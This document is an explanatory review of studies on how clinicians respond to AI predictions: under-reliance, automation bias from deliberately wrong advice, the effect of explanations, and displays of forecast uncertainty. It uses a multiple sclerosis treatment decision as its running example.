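The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists could see the AI's probabilities, their estimates moved about 18% closer to those probabilities on average but became no more accurate. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%.

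In the statistical model that best fits the data, radiologists gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26 and their own reading a weight of 0.88, where 1 is full weight. At a weight of 0.26, an AI prediction with a likelihood ratio of 3 multiplies the odds by about 1.3, so a radiologist who starts at 50% would move to 57%. At full weight, the radiologist would move to 75%.

Under-reliance alone cannot explain why accuracy failed to improve, because even a small move in the right direction improves accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. The AI improved accuracy when it confidently predicted that an abnormality was absent, but reduced it when its prediction was in the middle of the scale. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, radiologists tended to raise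 their own estimates when they should, on average, have lowered them.

A neurologist could easily count the same evidence twice, because a multiple sclerosis model and the neurologist both rely on the same relapses and disability scores. Telling neurologists to trust the model more would reduce under-reliance, but it would also make the double counting worse. Telling them what information the model used would be more useful, because they could then see which of their own observations it left out.

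Clinicians may make less use of information the model has not seen once they see its forecast. *Does AI Crowd Out Context?* examines how radiologists use clinical history with and without AI predictions. Without the predictions, the history improved their readings most in the cases where it was most valuable, but this relationship reversed when they saw both. A neurologist might similarly pay less attention to a scan that the model had not seen.

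These experiments gave clinicians little chance to learn how good the AI was. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists in an American hospital system as it introduced a tool that flags blood clots in the lungs. In the first year, radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged. By the second year they rejected 12%, and the rate then levelled off. They may have learned that the tool was usually right, or started checking it less carefully, and the data are consistent with both. After five years, some radiologists still rejected half of the flagged clots, while others rejected almost none.

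### The lung cancer vignette trial

The closest of these experiments to the example patient's case used a prognosis. *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy* (Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues, 2025) surveyed American oncologists who treat lung cancer. The analysis covers the 51 oncologists who finished the survey, out of 70 who began it. Each read three written cases of patients with metastatic non-small-cell lung cancer, whose prognoses were good, intermediate and poor. For each case, the oncologists estimated the patient's life expectancy in months and said whether they would refer the patient to palliative care and discuss advance care planning (the care the patient would want if they became sicker). They then saw the same case with one added sentence from a hypothetical algorithm, and answered again.

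Each oncologist saw the sentence in three formats, one per case, in random order. One gave a range, such as a life expectancy of 18 to 24 months. Another only compared the patient with the oncologist's other patients, as in "a poor prognosis". The third gave both.

The researchers counted an estimate as accurate if it fell within 33% of a benchmark. They took the benchmark from a published prognostic index. Treatment had improved since the index appeared, so they adjusted some of its figures after consulting five lung cancer specialists.

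| What the oncologists saw | Accurate estimates | Change from baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Case description only | 54.9% | – |
| Any algorithm output | 75.8% | +20.9 points |
| Comparison with other patients | 56.8% | +2.0 points |
| Range in months | 82.3% | +27.4 points |
| Range and comparison | 88.2% | +33.4 points |

Part of this gain is agreement with the display, because the researchers centred each range on the benchmark they used for scoring. For the patient with a benchmark of 21 months, the algorithm's range was 18 to 24 months, and any answer from about 14 to 28 months counted as accurate, so an oncologist could have copied any number from the range and been accurate by this measure. The comparison gave oncologists no number to copy and produced almost no gain.

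The trial shows that many oncologists will adjust a survival estimate when they see a number. It cannot show that they would become more accurate with a real algorithm, which would sometimes be wrong. The patients were also invented, so accuracy was measured against the index rather than actual survival. When asked what had contributed most to their estimate, oncologists chose the algorithm in only about a fifth of cases.

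The oncologists hardly changed their decisions after seeing the algorithm's output. Beforehand, they recommended advance care planning in 81.7% of cases and palliative care in 69.9%. Afterwards, they changed about two of their 153 answers on care planning (1.3%) and one of their 153 on palliative care (0.7%).

### When the estimate changes but the decision does not

A better estimate changes the decision to treat only if it is on the other side of the treatment threshold from the old one. The example patient's threshold is 20%. A neurologist who lowers an estimate from 50% to 30% would still treat her, and one who raises it from 5% to 15% would still not. The neurologist who started at 10% would make the right decision by adopting the AI's forecast of 30%. Moving only a third of the way would leave the estimate at about 17%, and the patient would go untreated. The same amount of under-reliance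 can therefore change one patient's treatment without affecting another's.

Parikh and colleagues suggest that the forecasts in their trial gave oncologists little reason to change their recommendations. In the case with a poor prognosis, 94% of oncologists had already recommended palliative care and 98% care planning, so the algorithm could change very little. In the case with a good prognosis, only 43% had recommended palliative care, but a survival forecast of 30 to 40 months gave the others no new reason to do so.

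The trial also used decisions that a forecast was unlikely to change. Guidelines recommend both palliative care and care planning for all three patients, whatever their prognosis, so an oncologist who follows them does not need the forecast to make either decision. The case for disease-modifying therapy in MS does depend on the risk, so the trial is weak evidence that a forecast would not change decisions about that therapy.

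The design may have discouraged changes too. The oncologists gave their answers moments before they saw the forecast, and changing them would have meant admitting that one added sentence had changed their minds. They also recommended palliative care and care planning more often than doctors do in practice, perhaps because they knew researchers would read their answers. This left fewer decisions open to change than there would be with real patients.

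Sometimes a doctor has already decided what to do. In *A Qualitative Study on Surgeon Perceptions of Risk Calculators*, a surgeon who knew that an emergency operation was dangerous asked, "if the risk calculator spit out 30%, what am I gonna do different?" Another described patients who wanted surgery, or refused it, whatever the risk. A surgeon who keeps the same plan in these situations is not necessarily under-relying on the forecast, since they may fully believe the 30% and have no better option.

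Practical limits also matter, since oncologists may not refer more patients if the palliative care team is full. Some clinicians are also unsure what to do with a probability. *Evaluating the impact of prediction models* describes interviews with physicians in a randomised trial of a tool that forecasts nausea and vomiting after surgery. Using the forecasts took considerable mental effort, especially because the physicians usually decided by intuition. They said that a recommended action for each risk level might make the tool easier to use. Parikh and colleagues note that earlier programmes that used forecasts to prompt clinicians did increase conversations about care.

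A changed estimate can still change a decision when the action depends on the probability and the clinician is near the threshold for acting. After a negative dipstick, the Danish physicians dropped 40% of their planned prescriptions but kept the rest, even though the test was familiar and they gave it full weight.

### Which clinicians use a forecast

Han, Dieckmann and colleagues (2016), in *Factors Affecting Physicians' Intentions to Communicate Personalized Prognostic Information to Cancer Patients*, tested several traits that might predict uptake. They gave 93 family physicians a written case of a patient with end-stage stomach cancer who wanted to know the prognosis. The physicians rated their willingness to discuss it, then saw a personalised estimate and answered again. The estimate made them more willing, and the change was larger among those who found prognostic models credible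 and those who scored higher on numeracy, the ability to work with numbers and probabilities. Each trait accounted for about a tenth of the variation.

Han and colleagues measured physicians' willingness to discuss a prognostic estimate with a dying patient. Physicians with more ambiguity aversion, a preference for known probabilities over uncertain ones, were less willing to do so, but the link was weak and could have arisen by chance. Making the estimate less precise had no effect. A physician who prefers not to discuss a forecast with the patient might still believe it and base treatment on it.

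Low numeracy is common enough among clinicians to matter. *Talking about risk in the context of genomic tests (TARGET)* describes a training programme in which 65 cancer clinicians took a short numeracy test. Only 58% could work out that a 0.0005 chance of infection means five infections among 10,000 exposed people. Clinicians who tolerated uncertainty less also felt less confident about discussing prognosis with patients who had early breast cancer.

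In the Danish experiment, physicians who used the AI tool were more likely to mention its accuracy or the extra data it drew on. Those who ignored it more often expressed general distrust or complained that they could not see how it worked. They also tended to work in clinics that used email and video consultations less and the telephone more. Physicians' age, sex, familiarity with generative AI and quality of prescribing made no clear difference to whether they used the tool.

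None of the Danish physicians mentioned legal liability, but doctors in Denmark rarely face personal sanctions over a patient's injury. Liability may matter more elsewhere. Participants in *The Value of Clinical Prediction Models in General Practice* thought clinicians who knew about a patient's risk would feel personally liable if they did not act on it quickly enough. This could lead doctors to act on a forecast or to avoid looking at it.

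Clinicians are more likely to use a forecast they find credible, but a model can seem credible without being accurate, and trusting such a model leads to over-reliance. Distrust can also be justified. *Facilitators and Barriers of the Use of Prognostic Models*, a review of research in acute neurological care, found that clinicians doubted the quality of the data behind the models and had difficulty accepting forecasts for patients with extreme characteristics. Forecasts for such patients are in fact less certain.

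## When clinicians follow a wrong forecast

If a neurologist correctly estimated the example patient's risk at 30% but then adopted Model B's forecast of 15%, the patient would go untreated because 15% is below the 20% threshold for treating her. Her outcome would not reveal the mistake, so researchers mostly study over-reliance in diagnosis, or in treatment decisions where experts can agree that advice is wrong.

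### How researchers measure over-reliance

The basic method compares clinicians' accuracy without AI, with correct AI advice, and with wrong AI advice. In an invented example, doctors judge 200 cases alone and then again with a tool that is right in 160 of them.

| AI advice | Cases | Doctors right without AI | Doctors right with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 160 | 112 (70%) | 144 (90%) |
| Wrong | 40 | 28 (70%) | 16 (40%) |
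| **All** | **200** | **140 (70%)** | **160 (80%)** |

Correct advice raises the doctors' accuracy by 20 points and wrong advice lowers it by 30, for an overall gain of 10 points. If p is the share of advice that is correct, the overall change is 20p − 30(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above 60%. If the tool were right half the time and the doctors reacted to its advice in the same way, they would be more accurate without it.

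The fall from 28 right answers to 16 can understate how many right answers the doctors abandoned. Suppose they changed 14 of the 28 to wrong answers and corrected 2 others. Then 50% of the initially right answers became wrong. This share measures over-reliance more directly because it leaves out the 10 cases that the doctors got wrong both times, where the AI may not have caused the mistake. Researchers can calculate it only if they record each doctor's answer before and after the advice.

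### Wrong advice in diagnosis

*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product, but the system was simulated. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

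| Radiologists | Accuracy with correct suggestions | Accuracy with wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures do not include the radiologists' accuracy without AI, so part of each drop comes from losing the help of correct suggestions. Still, inexperienced radiologists working alone would probably have rated more than a fifth of the mammograms correctly. Experience reduced the effect, but even the most experienced group misjudged more than half of the mammograms when the AI was wrong.

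*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan, tested 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI and evaluating its output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from the chatbot ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants consulted the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

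Physicians who received error-free chatbot recommendations put the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those who received a set in which half the recommendations contained errors. Because the other half were sound, the drop was probably larger in the cases with errors. But the trial had no group without access to the chatbot, so it cannot show whether physicians did worse with bad advice than they would have with none.

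Evidence from real patients is scarcer and harder to interpret. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which some physicians received a chatbot's assessment of the patient. A classifier trained to tell their notes from those of physicians without the chatbot did little better than chance. The researchers take this as compelling evidence that the physicians did not simply adopt the chatbot's assessments. However, the notes could also have been similar because the chatbot usually agreed with the physicians, and the comparison does not separate out the cases in which the chatbot was wrong.

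### Wrong advice about treatment

Two experiments are closer to the neurologist's decision because they tested advice on what to do. One was about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Intensive care doctors treat it with fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but nobody knows the best doses for a given patient.

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) studied 38 intensive care physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a patient chart, a working monitor and a researcher playing the nurse. For each of six patients, the physicians assessed the patient, chose doses, saw an AI recommendation and chose again. They also said whether they would stop the recommended dose if it were about to be given automatically. The researchers had written all six recommendations, of which four were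 safe and two were extreme overdoses or underdoses.

Physicians would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The paper's abstract gives a figure of 92% for clinicians who rejected unsafe advice, but this includes physicians who asked for a senior opinion instead of stopping it. In one of the two unsafe cases, the nurse then tried to change the physician's mind. Two physicians, both junior, switched from stopping the recommendation to accepting it.

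These rates may be too optimistic for other kinds of advice because, as Festor and colleagues acknowledge, extreme doses are easier to recognise than moderate errors. A forecast of 15% for a patient with mild MS would not look alarming, even if the right figure were 30%.

Physicians can also refuse advice and still be influenced by it. Festor and colleagues calculated the weight that physicians gave to each recommendation:

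weight = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate).

A weight of 0 means the physician ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it. If the neurologist starts at 30%, sees Model B's forecast of 15% and settles on 24%, they have moved 6 of the 15 points toward the forecast. That is a weight of 0.4, and the patient still gets treatment. The patient would go untreated only if the weight were above two-thirds. In the sepsis study, the average weight did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe recommendations, even though physicians were far more willing to stop the unsafe ones.

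The other experiment, *The impact of artificial intelligence-driven decision support on uncertain antimicrobial prescribing*, appeared in The Lancet Digital Health in 2025. Forty-two clinicians from 23 UK hospitals read descriptions of 12 patients on intravenous antibiotics and decided whether each could switch to tablets. They had AI advice for some cases and only the standard information for others.

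Many decisions were the same with or without the AI, and clinicians could identify and ignore incorrect advice. Where the AI made a difference, it moved them towards leaving the patient on intravenous treatment, cutting the odds of a switch away from it to about an eighth. The confidence interval was wide, from 0.03 to 0.50 times the original odds. *How AI decision support influences antibiotic prescribing*, from the research network CAMO-Net, links this effect to the caution that clinicians described in interviews, and says that the results challenge concerns about automation bias. That seems too strong for a study of 42 volunteers, especially as advice to continue intravenous treatment can also do harm, because switching early benefits patients and hospitals already do it too rarely.

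In these two studies, clinicians mostly resisted plainly dangerous advice and were readier to follow advice to carry on as before. It is hard to say what this implies for MS, because continuing intravenous antibiotics means both making no change and giving the more intensive treatment. For an untreated MS patient, making no change means giving no treatment. A neurologist who prefers not to change course would therefore more easily accept a forecast that is too low, while one that is too high would be easier to accept for a neurologist who fears undertreating her.

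### When explanations make wrong advice more persuasive

Developers often add explanations to help users spot an AI's mistakes. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025; published in Nature Medicine in August 2026), Xu, Hu and colleagues tested whether this works for skin conditions. They randomly assigned participants to see the AI's prediction and confidence either alone or with one of three explanations: a heat map of the important parts of the image, similar images, or text written by GPT-4V, a model that OpenAI has long since replaced.

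In one experiment, 623 people without medical training judged whether each of 12 images showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right about 10 of them and wrong about two. The table shows how many percentage points participants' accuracy changed by when they had the AI's help.

| Display | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
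| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Written explanations made people more likely to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong. They also produced the largest overall gain, 7.7 points, but only because five in six predictions were correct. If half had been wrong, the same reactions would have led to a loss of about 4 points with written explanations and 3 with the prediction alone.

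The explanations applied vague criteria to unclear or partly present features more often than they invented features, which they rarely did. In one case, the AI called a harmless but irregular mole a melanoma, and the explanation cited the mismatch between the mole's two halves. Someone without medical training could see the mismatch but could not tell that it was weak evidence of melanoma. The researchers note that their instructions to GPT-4V may have encouraged a confident tone.

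In the other experiment, 153 primary care physicians typed their own diagnoses for 12 images drawn from a wide range of skin diseases. Across correct and incorrect predictions combined, seeing the prediction raised the accuracy of their first-choice diagnosis by about 21 points. The gain was 25.8 points with the prediction alone and 17.7 with a written explanation, a difference that could be due to chance. Wrong predictions barely changed the physicians' accuracy with any of the displays, and Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians' expertise protected them.

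Part of this result has a simpler explanation, which is that the physicians' accuracy without AI was only 11.5%, so they had very few right answers to lose. A physician who replaces a wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis has followed bad advice, but their accuracy stays the same. The share of initially right answers that became wrong would be more informative, though very imprecise with so few right answers. The researchers have some better evidence that expertise helps. They gave the same task to 320 medical students, who relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether or not it was correct.

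Written explanations did help physicians judge their own answers. Physicians' confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy without AI (a correlation of 0.08), but the correlation was 0.49 with written explanations. Physicians who know which of their answers are likely to be wrong can order another test or ask a colleague, though the experiment allowed neither.

Other studies give little reason to rely on explanations as a safeguard. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues with a systematically biased model. Clinicians who saw the model's predictions were right 61.7% of the time. Adding explanations raised this to 63.9%, which was not a statistically significant improvement. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) reviews studies with clinicians. Explanations had a positive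 effect on trust in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it. Only six studies measured safety, and the effect was positive in two and negative in two.

Clinicians may also not read the explanations. Those in the antibiotic study used them only 9% of the time. Festor and colleagues tracked the gaze of 19 of the physicians in their study. These physicians looked at the AI screen more often when a recommendation was unsafe, but they did not look more at the AI's explanations or go back to the patient's chart and monitor to work out what was wrong.

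### Why clinicians accept wrong advice

One possible cause is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number or answer one sees. Xu and colleagues tested this by showing half their participants the AI's prediction before they had answered. The researchers classed participants as "deferential" if they were right only when the AI was right. Among physicians who were given written explanations, the share who were deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the AI's prediction came first. But each of the experiment's eight versions had only about 19 physicians, so the difference is about three or four people.

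The measure is also doubtful for this group. A physician who gets 11.5% of cases right has a 78% chance of getting both of any two cases wrong. Most such physicians would therefore count as deferential after seeing two wrong predictions, even if they had ignored the AI.

Time pressure is a plausible reason that clinicians follow wrong forecasts, but there is little direct evidence for it. In an editorial on the Jabbour study, Rohan Khera and colleagues wrote that time pressure would probably make errors from automation bias worse. The experiments described here did not test this, since Festor and colleagues put no time pressure on their physicians and everyone in the Pakistani trial had the same 75 minutes. A neurologist with a full waiting room has less time to ask why a forecast looks low, but nobody has measured how much difference that makes.

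Clinicians who are unsure of their own judgement may also defer more. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review of AI in medical education, reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI outputs more often, and that people defer more when an output is hard to check. This would make a two-year forecast a particular risk. In the study by Xu and colleagues, lay participants who deferred to the AI were initially 65.8% accurate, compared with 72.5% for the others. However, people who are junior or less accurate do not necessarily lack confidence. Less skilled people can also be right to give an accurate tool more weight, even though they will then follow more of its mistakes.

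Low confidence can protect patients if it leads doctors to ask for help. In the sepsis study, junior physicians asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases and senior physicians in 28%. Across the whole group, the rate of requests rose from 40% before the AI's advice to 57% after an unsafe recommendation. The physicians most influenced by unsafe advice tended to be the ones who asked.

### Failure to learn from outcomes

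In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) ran two online experiments with 223 physicians to test whether clinicians notice a bad tool after seeing enough of its results. The physicians treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease, one at a time. An AI had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as barely sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

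Patients' labels had no bearing on their recovery. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered either way. Afterwards, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The researchers took the difference between the two recovery rates as the correct answer, which was 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

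| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled barely sensitive | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Effective drug** | | | |
| Share of patients treated | 89% | 56% | – |
| Rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51 | 50 |
| **Useless drug** | | | |
| Share of patients treated | 78% | 37% | – |
| Rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

Physicians estimated the effective drug's effect almost exactly for patients labelled barely sensitive to it and overestimated it for the others. They still did not give the drug to 44% of the patients labelled barely sensitive, although it would have helped them as much as anyone else. Physicians were wrong about both the labels and the treatment when the drug was useless.

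The physicians' treatment choices helped hide the first error. Because they gave the effective drug to more of the patients labelled highly sensitive, about 65% of that group would have recovered, compared with 48% of the other group. A physician who kept only a rough count of recoveries would have concluded that the labels were right. To find the mistake, the physician had to compare recovery rates among treated patients in the two groups, which were about 70% in both.

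The researchers warn against applying these results directly to practice. The physicians knew nothing about the disease and had no information on how well the AI worked, so following it at first was reasonable. The experiment did not include a group with labels from another source, so the results do not show that physicians trust AI labels more than human ones. An earlier version of the experiment had similar results, although the participants were members of the public and the researchers did not attribute the labels to AI. The physicians' attitudes towards AI made no clear difference to how they used the drug.

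Even so, learning should have been easier here than in an MS clinic. The physicians saw 60 outcomes in one sitting, each about a second after the decision. A neurologist waits two years for each outcome, sees other patients in between, and gives stronger treatment to those with higher forecasts.

### Countermeasures

The best-known remedy for anchoring is for clinicians to record their own estimate before they see the AI's. Xu and colleagues recommend this, but their evidence is mixed. They report that seeing the AI's prediction first led to worse results when the prediction was wrong, but that final accuracy across all cases was about the same in either order, for both physicians and the public. Most of the predictions were correct, so making people defer less would also have led them to reject some good advice.

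Recording an estimate first does not fully protect clinicians from the AI's influence either. All the physicians in the sepsis study chose their doses before seeing the recommendation, and they changed them afterwards in 46% of cases. But if a clinic keeps its neurologists' estimates from before and after they see each forecast, it can calculate how much weight they give the forecasts. Once enough outcomes are known, it can also calculate whether the changes made their estimates more accurate.

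Second opinions look promising but have been tested only indirectly. In the sepsis study, physicians stopped 83% of unsafe recommendations, or 92% if requests for senior help are counted as well. The difference could be due to chance, and asking for help protects patients only if the senior colleague rejects the advice. Whether training helps is also unclear. The physicians in Pakistan did worse with flawed advice despite having taken a 20-hour course, but the study had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course reduced the damage. A running table of outcomes by forecast and treatment might help physicians learn, since Vinas and colleagues showed theirs only one recovery at a time.

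The law relies heavily on clinicians to catch an AI's errors. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, and Article 14 requires that the people responsible be able to remain aware of automation bias. These requirements do not yet apply to AI in medical devices. US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Clinicians in the antibiotic study could also review the basis for the recommendations, and they did so 9% of the time.

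## What showing or withholding uncertainty does to decisions

Clinicians may find it easier to catch a wrong forecast if they can see how uncertain it is. Developers can show the uncertainty next to the forecast, or they can use abstention, in which the system withholds any forecast it classifies as unreliable and leaves the decision to the clinician. Whether either approach helps depends on how clinicians react, which few studies have measured.

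### What an interval should change

Suppose two models both give the example patient a 30% risk of progression, one with an uncertainty interval of 25% to 35% and the other with an interval of 10% to 55%. If her neurologist has to decide today and knows nothing else about her risk, she should get treatment in either case. The expected gain rises in a straight line with the risk, so only the mean counts, and 30% is above her threshold of 20%. With B = 4 and H = 1, the gain is

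5p − 1.

To keep the arithmetic simple, the table replaces each interval with two equally likely risks that average 30%.

| Interval | Gain at the lower risk | Gain at the higher risk | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% to 35% | +0.25 (risk of 25%) | +0.75 (risk of 35%) | +0.50 |
| 10% to 55% | −0.50 (risk of 10%) | +1.50 (risk of 50%) | +0.50 |

Under the wide interval, treatment might do her more harm than good, but the larger gain if her risk is 50% makes up for this. Doctors learn to call a trial result inconclusive when its confidence interval includes zero effect. A neurologist who applied that rule here would withhold treatment because the wide interval includes 20%, and would give up half a unit per patient on average.

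The width of the interval matters when the neurologist can learn more before deciding. Suppose a brain scan would reveal which of the two risks in the table is correct. Under the narrow interval, both risks are above 20%, so the patient would get treatment whatever the scan showed. Under the wide interval, the scan would spare her the treatment if her risk turned out to be 10%. Her average gain would rise from 0.50 to 0.75 units, because she would gain 1.50 half the time and lose nothing the other half. The scan is therefore worth having if its drawbacks, including the delay, amount to less than 0.25 units, a quarter of the harm of one unneeded treatment. A real scan would be less conclusive, so it would be worth less. The same reasoning applies to waiting three months for another EDSS score, except that her disability might progress in the meantime.

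An interval also helps the neurologist weigh the model against other evidence. Imagine that the neurologist has followed 40 untreated patients very like this one, none of them in the model's data, and that four of them (10%) progressed within two years. By the formula for effective sample size, a forecast of 30% with the narrow interval is about as precise as observing 320 such patients. With the wide interval, it is about as precise as observing 16. Pooling each forecast with the neurologist's 40 patients gives

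narrow interval: (320 × 30% + 40 × 10%) / 360 = 28%

wide interval: (16 × 30% + 40 × 10%) / 56 = 16%.

The patient should now get treatment under the narrow interval but not under the wide one, because a less precise forecast should move the neurologist's own estimate less. The decision still depends only on the mean. Few neurologists have 40 such patients to draw on. If the interval reflects only the size of the dataset, this calculation gives the model too much weight.

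Intervals can also be useful before a model reaches the clinic. Riley and colleagues argue that regulators and guideline writers should see them when deciding whether to endorse a model. If its forecasts are much less certain for a minority group than for everyone else, they cannot tell that from the point estimates alone.

The groups of patients and members of the public that Riley and colleagues consulted also generally wanted to know how uncertain their own predictions were. One member of a group for Ewing sarcoma, a rare cancer, recalled a consultant telling a patient that they had a 70% chance of survival. This person wondered how reliable the figure could have been, and thought that an interval might have led to a different choice of treatment.

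Even so, Riley and colleagues advise against showing intervals to every patient by default. A 30% risk is already hard to explain without an interval, because the patient's own outcome remains uncertain. Some patients would rather not have the extra information, especially if only one treatment is available. Others dislike uncertainty enough that seeing a wide interval changes their choice, and the straight-line formula doesn't account for this preference.

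### What deployed systems show

Most AI risk forecasts available to clinicians show no confidence interval. Gray, Page and colleagues (2024), in *Risk and Uncertainty Communication in Deployed AI-based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, reviewed 130 systems that were in clinical use, had been tested in practice or were freely available online. Sixty-eight gave a bare probability, such as "risk of X = 70%". The review cites only six that gave confidence intervals, four around a probability and two around a score.

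A probability on its own can be ambiguous. One tool for sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep, gave an invented patient a probability of 31%. Gray and colleagues point out that this could mean that 31% of similar patients have the condition, that the patient has it on 31% of nights, or that episodes take up 31% of the patient's sleep. A full sentence stating what the 31% referred to would have cleared this up, but an interval would not.

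Many systems also sort patients into risk levels, which can hide whether a patient's risk is high enough to treat. Only 35 of the papers described how their system set these levels, and 17 of those systems used an arbitrary cut-off. One system labelled every probability below 50% as low risk. That rule would label the example patient low risk, although her 30% risk is well above her treatment threshold.

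Gray and colleagues suggest that a range of 29% to 33% would imply a stable and reliable result, while a range of 5% to 95% would mean that clinicians should not rely on the algorithm. They are right about the wide range if the clinician has other evidence. But a narrow range does not show that a result is reliable, since a badly calibrated model such as Model B can also produce one.

Developers tested how stated uncertainty affected decisions for only one of the 130 systems. That system could return "unsure" instead of a prediction, and they checked whether this reduced missed cases.

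### Ways of displaying uncertainty

The same forecast can look quite different depending on the format. The displays below are invented for the example patient.

| Format | What the neurologist might see | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Interval | Risk of progression 30% (17% to 43%) | Which sources of uncertainty the range includes |
| Confidence score | No progression, confidence 70% | How precise the 70% is |
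| Natural frequency | Of 100 patients like her, 30 will progress | How precise the 30 is |
| Words | Progression unlikely, low certainty | What "unlikely" and "low" mean in numbers |

The confidence score in this table gives no information beyond the risk, because 70% confidence that she will not progress is the same as a 30% risk that she will. It may even mislead, since "no progression" sounds like a reason not to treat her.

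QRISK3 states a risk as a natural frequency, which is a count of people, and also draws the count as a grid of small figures. Gray and colleagues favour natural frequencies because people find them easier to understand than percentages, but they worry that the format directs attention to the average of 100 similar patients when the doctor has to decide about one. Percentages have the same limit, though less obviously, because a risk is always a frequency in some group.

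There is some evidence that stating uncertainty as a frequency improves reliance as well as understanding. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) summarises an experiment by Cao and colleagues on skin cancer screening, in which users who saw the model's uncertainty as a frequency adjusted their reliance more appropriately. The format also reduced confirmation bias, the tendency of people to favour evidence for what they already believe. The quality of users' decisions varied with their age and familiarity with statistics, so a format that works for one group of clinicians may not work for another.

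The review *Responsible Integration of AI in Cancer Genomics* (2026) warns that clinicians may ignore uncertainty information that is too complex or fits poorly into their work, and treat the AI's output as simply correct or incorrect.

Nurses had similar complaints in *Clinician-in-the-Loop Smart Home System to Detect Urinary Tract Infection Flare-Ups* (2025), which showed 42 nurses a plain prediction, a simple interval and an interval from conformal prediction. They had mixed views of the plain prediction and disliked the simple interval, which they found unclear and of little clinical value. The paper reports that the nurses could interpret the conformal interval, which was narrower. One comment was that the output could help in deciding whether to order a urine test. But the survey only collected opinions about graphs and did not test whether the nurses would order the right tests.

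### The pharmacist trial

*Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) is one of the few randomised tests of an uncertainty display. Thirty American pharmacists compared photographs of pills in a bottle with a reference image and decided whether to accept or reject the bottle. Each pharmacist made 100 checks alone and 100 with AI.

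The researchers randomly assigned 15 pharmacists to use an AI that showed whether the pills matched on features such as colour and shape. The other 15 saw the same display plus a histogram of the model's predicted probabilities. The model made 50 slightly different predictions for each image, so a wide spread in the histogram meant the prediction was unstable. The model is normally about 98% accurate, but the researchers chose images that lowered this to 79% so that the pharmacists would see enough errors.

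| Bottle and AI advice | Checks per pharmacist | Correct without AI | Correct with plain AI | Correct with AI and histogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right drug, AI advised accepting | 60 | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Right drug, AI advised rejecting | 16 | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| Wrong drug, AI advised rejecting | 22 | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrong drug, AI advised accepting | 2 | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
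| **All checks** | **100** | **91.3%** | **94.2%** | **93.1%** |

Lester and colleagues conclude that the histogram protected pharmacists against advice to accept the wrong drug. That conclusion is based on only two checks per pharmacist, or 30 decisions in each group. Pharmacists with the histogram got 25 right, and those with the plain AI got 23.

The results for good advice are based on many more decisions. When the advice was good, pharmacists with the histogram caught more of the wrong drugs but also rejected 5.9% of the right ones, compared with 0.8% with the plain AI. The researchers think the histogram made pharmacists doubtful and therefore more cautious, whatever the AI advised. But when the AI raised false alarms, pharmacists with the histogram rejected fewer of the right drugs than those with the plain AI, which does not fit this explanation.

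The balance would differ in a real pharmacy, where nearly all bottles are correct. Suppose that 15 of every 1,000 bottles contained the wrong drug, that the AI's advice was always right, and that pharmacists reacted as they did in the trial. The histogram would then prevent about 0.6 dispensing errors per 1,000 bottles and cause about 50 extra rejections of correct ones. That is roughly 80 needless double-checks per prevented error, which might be a worthwhile trade-off if the wrong drug could seriously harm someone.

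Pharmacists with the histogram were also 0.3 to 1.9 seconds faster per check than those with the plain AI. The histogram may not be the reason, because that group was about seven years younger on average. The task was also very different from prognosis, because the pharmacists could find the right answer by looking carefully at the screen, whereas a neurologist has nothing to check a two-year forecast against.

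### More trust without better decisions

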